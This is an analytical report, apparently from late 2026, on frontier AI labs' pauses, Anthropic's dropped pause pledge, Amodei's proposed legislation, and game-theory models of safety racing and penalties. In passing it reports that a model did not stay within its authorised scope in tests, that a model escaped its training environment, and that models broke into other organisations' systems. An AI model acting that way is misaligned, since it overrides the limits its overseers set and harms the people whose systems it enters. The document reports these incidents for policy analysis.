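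Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company now publishes risk reports and roadmaps of its safety goals instead.

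Anthropic's argument is about equilibrium. It may well be correct about a pause by one company, but it equally supports binding every company at once. It also means that the promise failed before any model had tested it in public, so there is no observed case of a developer honouring such a commitment against its commercial interest.

### What the companies did in 2026

Companies still held models back. In June, only trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, though Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had just added another 150 organisations.

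GPT-6 Astra is an example of how OpenAI applies its Critical level. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model would reach that level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rollout began two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

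OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of test results stopping a release. No statute required OpenAI to shelve the release, and doing so did not settle what the company would do with the model internally.

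The training pauses of summer and autumn affected earlier stages:

- In August, OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.
- That same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
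- After a model escaped its training environment on 20 September, OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It later resumed training with internet access blocked.
- In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model to January, by at least six weeks.

The November delay is the best documented of these. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also put off the full internal deployment of a frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones. The number of issues comes from the company and doesn't show how serious they were, but it suggests that a pause can lead to safety work as well as provide more time. The training delay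 came nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart.

Some rivals did not slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after September, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

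These events can't serve as a trial of deployment rules, even though some companies held back while others moved ahead. No deployment rule required OpenAI or Anthropic to act as they did, and most of the summer's measures followed breaches during testing. The companies changed training, internal use and release at almost the same time, so nobody can attribute a later fall in incidents to the restriction on release. Other pressures arrived in the same months. The EU's powers took effect five days before the Astra warning, the Accord followed in September, and Anthropic listed its shares in November. Google may have planned its releases for those dates all along.

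A cleaner test would need a rule that applies to some developers earlier than to similar ones, and records of what each developer did in-house before and after the rule applied. New York's Act will not provide this test because it will take effect on the same day for all large developers that offer their models in the state, and they already follow much the same rules in California.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

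*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law with five elements, most of which would apply before release.

| Principle | What a developer would have to do or accept | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents | Start of training, internal deployment, release |
| Testing and auditing | Pass mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, which could lead to a block | Training, internal deployment, release |
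| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have | All stages, continuously |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | Internal deployment |
| Pacing | Keep the growth of capabilities in step with safety | Training and deployment |

The fourth principle targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei considers this dangerous if no humans take part, and believes that current models can't yet do it but may soon. The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. It is about as long as the initial wait annawang proposed, but narrower because it bars only capabilities research.

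Amodei offers two methods of pacing, according to a summary by the Russian news agency Prime. A law could cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research and development. Alternatively, a public body could set capability thresholds, attach a safety requirement to each, and block the training or deployment of models that reach a threshold without meeting its requirement. He prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. But thresholds would be far harder to administer, because the regulator would have to measure both capability and safety, whereas computing power is a physical quantity.

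The November essay goes further than Anthropic's proposals from a few months earlier. In June, Amodei proposed regulating AI the way aircraft are inspected, with tests that a system must pass before release, as The Decoder reported. The company's draft bill, which left any decision to block to a federal judge, would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, as Baker Botts noted in early November. The essay proposes an administrative process that could block training and internal use as well as release, and it would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum in most areas.

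Critics who fear loss of control find the proposals too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near a precipice, when one ought to stop. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

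*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the simulation, a 60-day wait delays ASI by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the one that is waiting. The simulated delays would be longer if each new AI model were much better than the last. A developer could also try to avoid the wait by keeping each new model just below the threshold for "significantly more capable", and Amodei's outline does not settle how a regulator would set that threshold.

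thezvi supports much of the proposal but doubts that it can be enforced. The leading laboratories already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. A company that wanted to could write a risk report that satisfied the letter of the law and revealed nothing. Even the voluntary commitment to embedded evaluators has fallen short of employee-like access, because companies also want to protect their intellectual property. The power to block would answer part of this objection, provided that the agency had the evidence and the confidence to use it.

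Others worry about the regulator and competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan to align AI but not the officials who could shut it down, as Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects that if rules are written for the few companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will shape the rules and shut out newcomers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* mentions similar criticism of Amodei's earlier essay. Anthropic's June framework would exempt developers that earn $500 million or less a year from AI and spend $1 billion or less a year on AI research. That would spare small companies the cost of compliance, but it doesn't address Le Pogam's concern that large companies would shape the rules.

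Another objection is that China would catch up. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with strict export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, an end to remote access from China to data centres, and better protection of model weights. He says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Gould and Bostock's estimate is right and Chinese developers did not slow down, a 60-day wait in the United States alone would use up between a third and two-thirds of a lead of that size, and the export controls would have to offset that loss.

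Some legislators reject pacing altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, whereas Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

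## Why competing developers release too early

None of the laws in the previous section requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model, so developers mostly decide for themselves when to release. In most economic models of that decision, competition leads developers to release sooner, or with less safety work, than they would all prefer. In one model, competition can also make them wait too long. The findings below are theoretical, except for those from a study of competition among biologists.

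### An illustrative game

The following game is invented. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each either tests its model before release or skips testing. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one skips, it wins 80 percent of the time. If the winner skipped, there is a 25 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The expected payoffs are:

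- both test: 0.5 × 100 = 50 each;
- one skips: 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60 for the firm that skips, and 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the firm that tests;
- both skip: 0.5 × 0.75 × 100 = 37.5 each.

| A firm's own payoff | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | 20 |
| Firm skips | 60 | 37.5 |

Skipping testing has a higher payoff in both columns, so both firms skip it. Each then expects 37.5 instead of the 50 it would get if both tested, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better with one choice whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it.

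The result depends on how much speed helps. If skipping won only 60 percent of the time against a rival that tests, its expected payoff would be 45, less than the 50 from testing. Against a rival that skips, testing would yield 40 and skipping 37.5, so both firms would test without any rule.

### How a close rival reduces safety

Developers can skimp on safety a little or a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published a model that allows for this, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate and extend it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, which is how fast it could build a transformative AI without any precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's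 safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team considers a rival's victory as good as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore be as safe as it likes up to the point where the two are equal, which is

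*s* = Δ / *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose full safety.

Additional teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the expected gap between first and second place. The table applies the model's formula for average disaster risk to a few cases. A higher *μ* means differences in capability are larger relative to the cost of safety.

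| Maximum capability *μ* | Enmity *e* | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 83% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |

Nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*, and the model assumes that a team with no safety is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. The comparisons between cells are more informative. In these examples, halving enmity lowers the risk of disaster about as much as cutting the number of teams from five to two.

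Armstrong and his co-authors also found that risk can rise when teams learn more about their positions in the race. Any rule that makes developers reveal how capable their unreleased models are could therefore increase risk.

Sharing the prize can reduce enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The firms would have to believe that the winner would pay. If the winner gives away half, and the firms regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. The leader in the example above would then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32.

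### Why a larger disaster may not slow the race

It seems natural to expect developers to hold back if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not if the disaster would hit all of them equally. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work humans can. It is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

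first = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second = −(1 − *π*)*D*.

A player wants to be first when the upper line exceeds the lower one. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines and cancels, so the condition is *V* > *I*/*π*, which does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

For example, let *I* be 10 and *π* be 80 percent. Each player tries to deploy first as soon as AGI is worth 12.5. But if each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, deploying doesn't break even until AGI is worth 37.5, and if each would lose 1,000, the break-even value is 262.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. If AGI is worth 30 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the player that deploys first expects to lose 6, but it still deploys because it would expect to lose 20 by coming second.

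Tan compares deploying first with being second, which means that the rival deploys right away with the same chance of disaster. The weak point is that this leaves out the possibility that neither deploys yet. Both would then get zero for now, which is better than losing 6, and could use the time to make the system safer. Tan answers that the race is already under way, so a player should assume that its rival will go ahead. The cancellation therefore applies to a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but less well to one that could find out whether it is, or could agree with it to wait.

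Tan adds that developers who think they are safer than their rivals have more reason to hurry. If a developer believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, it expects deploying first to save a tenth of the catastrophe cost, *D*. With *D* at 100, this "saviour premium" is worth 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would want to go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them is right. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

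Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the racers, because the winner would still take everything. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after their models broke into other organisations' systems, but most of those pauses lasted weeks, and no one at the time was about to win the kind of race Tan describes.

### Whether more competitors add to the danger

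*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models firms that decide how tightly to restrain a new technology. Looser restraints make a firm's product stronger, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restraints any firm chooses. A firm that is stricter than its least strict rival therefore reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the firms end up with equally loose restraints. How loose these are depends only on the firm that most wants to win, so making the other firms more cautious would change nothing.

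In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how much a small advantage improves a firm's chance of winning. The prize is worth a tenth of what a firm would lose in a catastrophe. If loosening restraints by 10 percent gives a firm a 57 percent chance of beating a single rival, the probability of catastrophe with two firms is 6.7 percent. If the same step gives it a 95 percent chance, the probability is 42 percent, although the firms would lose just as much in a catastrophe. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every firm to be as reckless as possible, since no firm can protect itself by being careful alone.

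The danger is greatest with two firms, provided that winning is worth no more to a firm than avoiding a catastrophe. With ten firms, the two probabilities fall to 2.6 and 21 percent. This is because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each firm however many others it destroys. A single firm would take no risk in this model because it would win anyway.

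A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

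In Polborn's earlier model, every firm ends up with a product and the strongest is most likely to win, whereas in the later one the first to finish wins. Armstrong's model, like the later one, has a single successful inventor and becomes more dangerous with more teams. The current AI market is closer to the earlier model because several companies sell comparable products, but that could change if one of them got far enough ahead. Without measurements, the theory can't show whether a rule that drives small developers out of the market would make the race safer.

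Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), is similar to Tan's: a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the same critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may leave more room for safety work, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk.

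The model gives some support to voluntary promises. If one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This does not happen in the illustrative game, where a firm that knows its rival will test still earns more by skipping the test. The results differ presumably because real firms can slow down by degrees, so each can respond to slightly less pressure from a rival by slowing slightly itself. But the promise has to be credible, and Anthropic has already dropped its own pledge to pause. Bueno de Mesquita notes that a common rule would relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a company may call for regulation out of self-interest as well as public spirit.

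### When firms wait too long

Choi and colleagues analyse a race in which a firm can also learn from its rival's mistakes. Each of two firms can release its product in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. A test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one. Release reveals whether a product is safe, and a firm withdraws any product that proves unsafe. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

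The firms release too early when tests are good and the first mover's advantage is large. To take an example that fits the model, suppose that the market is worth 100 in each period and an unsafe product would cost a lone seller 1,000. The two products rely on the same technology, which has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases alone in the first period therefore expects to lose 10 in that period (90 − 100). If tests are perfect, the firms would earn more together by waiting, since they would learn just as much at no cost. Whether they do wait depends on the share of the market that a first mover would keep:

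- At 70 percent, the head start is worth 18, which more than covers the loss of 10. Each firm releases early whatever the other does.
- At 60 percent, the head start is worth 9, so releasing alone doesn't pay. But if the rival releases, joining it costs only 5, because the two share the market and the liability. Either both release or both wait, depending on what each expects of the other. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome to a fear of missing out.
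- At 55 percent, the head start is worth 4.5, and both firms wait.

Suppose instead that the risk is 12.5 percent, tests catch only 80 percent of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms release early, each expects 25 over the two periods. If both wait, each expects about 21. If only one releases, it expects 15 and its rival 35, because the rival learns whether the shared technology is safe without releasing its own product. Waiting is now the better choice whatever the other firm does (35 against 25, or 21 against 15), but both would earn more if both released, so this too is a prisoner's dilemma.

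As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the model's outcome shifts from premature release to excessive waiting, and then to a range in which nobody should release early and nobody does. In the version where liability equals one period's profit, a 60 percent risk can produce premature release if the first mover keeps more than 75 percent of the market. If it keeps less, the typical failure is excessive waiting, although fear of missing out can still set off a race. Above a risk of about 73 percent, competition makes no difference. Either failure can get worse when developers use similar technology. Both products are then more likely to be safe, which raises the value of a head start, but a rival's release is also more informative, which encourages waiting. Better tests have no consistent effect.

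"Too long" here means longer than would be best for the two firms' combined profit, which may not be too long for society. When a disaster would do great harm to outsiders, Choi and colleagues find that it is generally best for society if both firms wait, unless the second period counts for much more than the first. The value of learning from a release also depends on being able to withdraw the product before it does further damage, and developers can't withdraw published weights. Excessive waiting is therefore most plausible for hosted models whose failures would be limited. The delays of 2026 also show little sign of excessive waiting, since the companies attributed them to their own test results and security problems. Where firms did wait too long, a rule that delayed release further would make the problem worse.

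### Evidence from structural biology

These models can't show how strongly real people respond to the pressure of a race. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures that response among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which gives every structure objective quality scores. These scores can be used to compare how carefully different projects were done. Such comparisons are rarely possible in science and are even harder for unreleased AI models.

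A scientist who keeps working on a structure improves it but risks being beaten to publication. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush these projects the most and do their lowest-quality work on them. As predicted, structures that looked more promising in advance had more teams working on them, took less time and were of lower quality.

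Another possible explanation is that important molecules are harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, but it should have been about as strong if difficulty were the whole explanation. The evidence is observational because nobody assigned scientists to competitive projects at random, but the comparison makes it much more likely that competition caused at least part of the drop in quality.

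Improving the low-quality structures added since the data bank opened in 1971 would cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The penalty for coming second is fairly modest. According to a summary by iSchools, projects that lost the race were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal. The 877 structural biologists surveyed overestimated both this penalty and the chance of being beaten, which they put at 27 percent on average.

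If a penalty of this size leads careful people to hurry, the much larger rewards in AI could well do the same. But other scientists can redo a poor structure, and an AI developer whose product causes a disaster may lose much more than a biologist with a mediocre result. The study is therefore better evidence that racing reduces care than it is of how large the effect would be in AI. The survey also suggests that some of the pressure comes from exaggerated fears. Accurate information about rivals might relieve those fears, although in Armstrong's model, where teams have no such misconceptions, more information can make the race more dangerous.

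### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that people often use to argue that a race for AGI is inevitable. It argues that racing is dangerous for the racer too, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If these drawbacks are large enough, racing isn't in a player's own interest.

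*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a related case with a simple model of two sides that could each build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes. A side that builds alone gains *W* if it keeps control of its system. With probability *q* it loses control, and both sides suffer a loss of *D*. Building alone is then worse than a joint pause if *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, or

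*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. In this version of the race, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds, so there are two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which they pause. According to Tan, a 2025 model from RAND changes in a similar way once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

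The illustrative game behaves the same way if a disaster costs each firm 100 on top of the lost prize, whoever causes it:

| A firm's own payoff | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | 0 |
| Firm skips | 40 | 12.5 |

A firm should now test only if its rival tests. When the rival tests, skipping raises the chance of disaster from zero to 20 percent, and any extra loss above 50 is enough to deter the firm from skipping. When the rival skips, the chance is already 20 percent and skipping as well raises it only to 25 percent, so the extra loss would have to exceed 350 for the firm to test. Tan's cancellation is an extreme version of this second case, in which the firm's choice does not affect the risk.

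The objection is therefore correct for disasters that would hurt the developers badly, but it doesn't make restraint inevitable. Racing is still an equilibrium in a stag hunt, and also in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can. A joint pause is unstable if any side puts the risk below its own threshold, because that side would rather build alone. Estimates of the risk differ widely, and the value that leaders place on winning may too. One commenter on the essay points out that a leader might expect superintelligence to save him from dying of old age. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

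The essay is about whether to build superintelligence at all. The original prisoner's dilemma probably describes most releases better, because the developer has much less at stake and much of the harm falls on customers and bystanders. Inspections that convince each firm that the others are testing may be enough in a stag hunt. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by skipping tests even when it knows that its rivals are testing, so a rule also has to make skipping less profitable, for example through fines or liability.

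## How strong a penalty at release must be

In the example game from the previous section, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each does better by skipping tests whatever its rival does. A penalty changes this if it exceeds the firm's gain from skipping. That gain depends on what the rival does, so there are two thresholds for the penalty, one for when the rival tests and one for when it skips.

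### A fine for skipping tests

Let *F* be the fine that a firm expects to pay if it skips testing, whether or not it wins the race.

| A firm's own payoff | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | 20 |
| Firm skips | 60 − *F* | 37.5 − *F* |

A firm gains 10 by skipping testing when its rival tests, so mutual testing becomes an equilibrium once *F* exceeds 10. It gains 17.5 by skipping when its rival also skips, because a firm that tests alone rarely wins. *F* must therefore exceed 17.5 for testing to be the better choice whatever the rival does.

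If the fine is between 10 and 17.5, the firms may both test or both skip testing, depending on what each expects the other to do. A fine of 12 might therefore change nothing if both firms were already skipping. A regulator could start with a fine above 17.5 and later lower it to 12, since by then each firm would expect the other to test.

The expected fine is the actual fine multiplied by the probability that the regulator detects the offence, so doubling the detection rate halves the actual fine required. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the actual fine must be above 100, the value of the whole prize, to reach the first threshold and above 175 to reach the second.

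With these invented payoffs, even a fine that offenders are certain to pay must exceed a tenth of the prize. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, if it applied to skipped tests, would be enough only for prizes below $10 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, which would be enough for prizes below €3 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, and the lost sales would cost more when the prize is larger.

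### Liability after a disaster

Suppose there is no fine, but the winner must pay *L* if its product causes a disaster. A firm that skips tests pays only if it wins and the disaster happens. Against a rival that tests, the probability is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent, so the expected payment exceeds the gain of 10 when *L* is above 50. Against a rival that skips, the probability is 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 percent and the gain is 17.5, so *L* must be above 140.

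| Penalty | Both testing is an equilibrium above | Testing is always better above |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, certain detection | 10 | 17.5 |
| Fine, 50% detection | 20 | 35 |
| Fine, 10% detection | 100 | 175 |
| Liability after a disaster | 50 | 140 |

The second liability threshold is larger than the prize, and a disaster destroys the prize before the firm has to pay, so the money must come from the firm's other assets. If these are worth 60, a court award of 140 deters the firm no more than an award of 60. Mutual testing can then be an equilibrium, but no award can make testing the better choice against a rival that skips testing. If these assets are worth less than 50, liability cannot deter the firm.

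The disaster may also destroy evidence or kill the people who would have sued. Tan notes that after an existential catastrophe there would be no one left to pay. A fine avoids these problems, but the regulator must be able to tell whether the firm really tested its product.

### Liability when the developer shares the disaster

In Tan's preemption model, the shared cost of a catastrophe, *D* for each player, drops out of the decision to go first. A private liability *P* that falls only on the player that deployed does affect this decision. With deployment cost *I* and probability *π* that the system is safe, a player in a winner-takes-all race wants to go first once AGI is worth more than

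[*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*] / *π*.

In the earlier example, *I* was 10, *π* was 80 percent and *D* was 100. Without liability, each player tries to deploy as soon as AGI is worth 12.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until it was worth 62.5. A liability of 50 raises the players' threshold only to 25. A liability of 200 raises it to 62.5, in line with Tan's rule that the liability must be twice *D*.

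A liability of *D*, the harm to the rival, is too small because the player's own loss has also dropped out of the decision. The liability has to cover both losses. If the catastrophe also harmed bystanders, a planner would count their losses too, and the liability would have to be even larger.

Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best for severe but survivable failures. Developers would deposit the money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Such a deposit is in effect a fine, but in Tan's equation the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If a developer that deployed without a certificate were sure to lose its deposit, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example, instead of 200.

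A developer may still consider the whole prize worth the deposit, so Tan suggests combining liability with prize-sharing. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the prize would raise the threshold to 62.5 without any liability.

### A race in which developers copy success

With a fine between 10 and 17.5, the illustrative game allows two outcomes and does not predict which will occur. Evolutionary game theory offers a way to choose between them by asking which behaviour would spread if players copied whoever did better. Han and colleagues apply this idea in the race model from the first section. In full, it works as follows:

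1. The race lasts *W* rounds. In each round, two developers share an income *b* from the products they already have. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and if they finish together, they share it.
2. In each round, a developer acts safely, at a cost of *c*, or unsafely, at no cost and *s* times the speed. A developer that is always unsafe therefore finishes in *W*/*s* rounds.
3. A setback, which costs a developer everything, has probability *p* if the developer is always unsafe and half of that if it is unsafe half the time. In each round there is also a chance that someone exposes an unsafe developer, which then loses that round's income.
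4. Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safely and then copies its rival's previous move.
5. Developers in a population of 100 race in pairs and compare their average payoffs per round. The better another developer has done, the more likely a developer is to adopt its strategy. Occasionally, one tries a strategy at random.

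A race is short when the prize is worth far more than the income earned along the way. Ignoring that income, the average payoffs per round, in units of *B*/*W*, are:

| A developer's own payoff | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, the lower limit from the first section. Above the upper limit, safe behaviour spreads, because it does better on average than unsafe behaviour against a population that is half safe and half unsafe. This requires the upper row to have the larger sum, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

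For *s* = 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent. At a 50 percent risk, which is between them, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.375 each. But when an unsafe developer competes with a safe one, the unsafe one gets 0.75 and the safe one gets nothing, so others copy the unsafe developer. Conditional safety does not help because the unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it.

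In the illustrative game, the payoffs from testing add up to 70 and those from skipping add up to 97.5 − 2*F*, so by the same criterion testing would spread if the expected fine *F* were above 13.75. The corresponding threshold for liability is about 85.

Sanctions are necessary over a wider range of risks when more developers compete. With five developers and the same *s*, unsafe behaviour spreads up to a risk of 94 percent, while the lower limit of the range where sanctions are needed stays at 33 percent. The range widens because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

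### When a sanction lowers welfare

When the risk is below the lower limit, enforcing safety reduces the racers' average payoff. The follow-up papers call this over-regulation. For instance, at *s* = 1.5 and a risk of 20 percent, a sanction that made every racer act safely would cut the average payoff from 0.6 to 0.5.

This result depends on how much speed is worth in the model. Because payoffs are averaged per round, a prize won in two-thirds of the time counts for one and a half times as much. If a prize counted the same whenever it arrived, two unsafe developers would do worse than two safe ones at any risk above zero, and over-regulation in the short race would disappear. The true value of speed is presumably between these two cases.

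The model leaves out bystanders, and counting them would lower the limit. If each lost prize also harmed people outside the race by nine times its value, the limit would fall from 33 to 3.3 percent. Han and colleagues did examine disasters that hurt the other racers, and the limits for a short race stayed the same, which is unsurprising because a safe developer facing an unsafe one had almost nothing to lose.

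### Long races

In a very long race, the prize is so distant that speed hardly matters and income along the way matters more. In the model's main example, the developers share an income of 4 per round and safety costs each of them 1, so two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers earn 2(1 − *p*) each if nobody exposes them, which is more than 1 when the risk *p* is below 50 percent.

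Developers may still become too cautious by the model's standard. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent and that unsafe developers have a 50 percent chance of being exposed in each round. Two unsafe developers then earn 1.2 each, while two safe ones earn 1 each. But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 0.96, because the safe developer gets the whole market whenever its rival is exposed. Developers therefore copy the safe one, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 1. Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring here, whereas one would advise more in a short race at intermediate risk.

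The advice depends heavily on the cost of safety, which here is half of a safe developer's income. If it were a tenth, two safe developers would earn 1.8 each, which is more than two unsafe developers could earn at this risk, even with no monitoring.

Without monitoring, developers in the model are also too cautious when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent. This happens because conditionally safe developers retaliate against unsafe ones, but the payoff formula leaves out their own risk of a setback when they do. If retaliation carried the usual risk, conditional safety would prevail only where it also raised the average payoff.

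### Punishments, rewards and pledges

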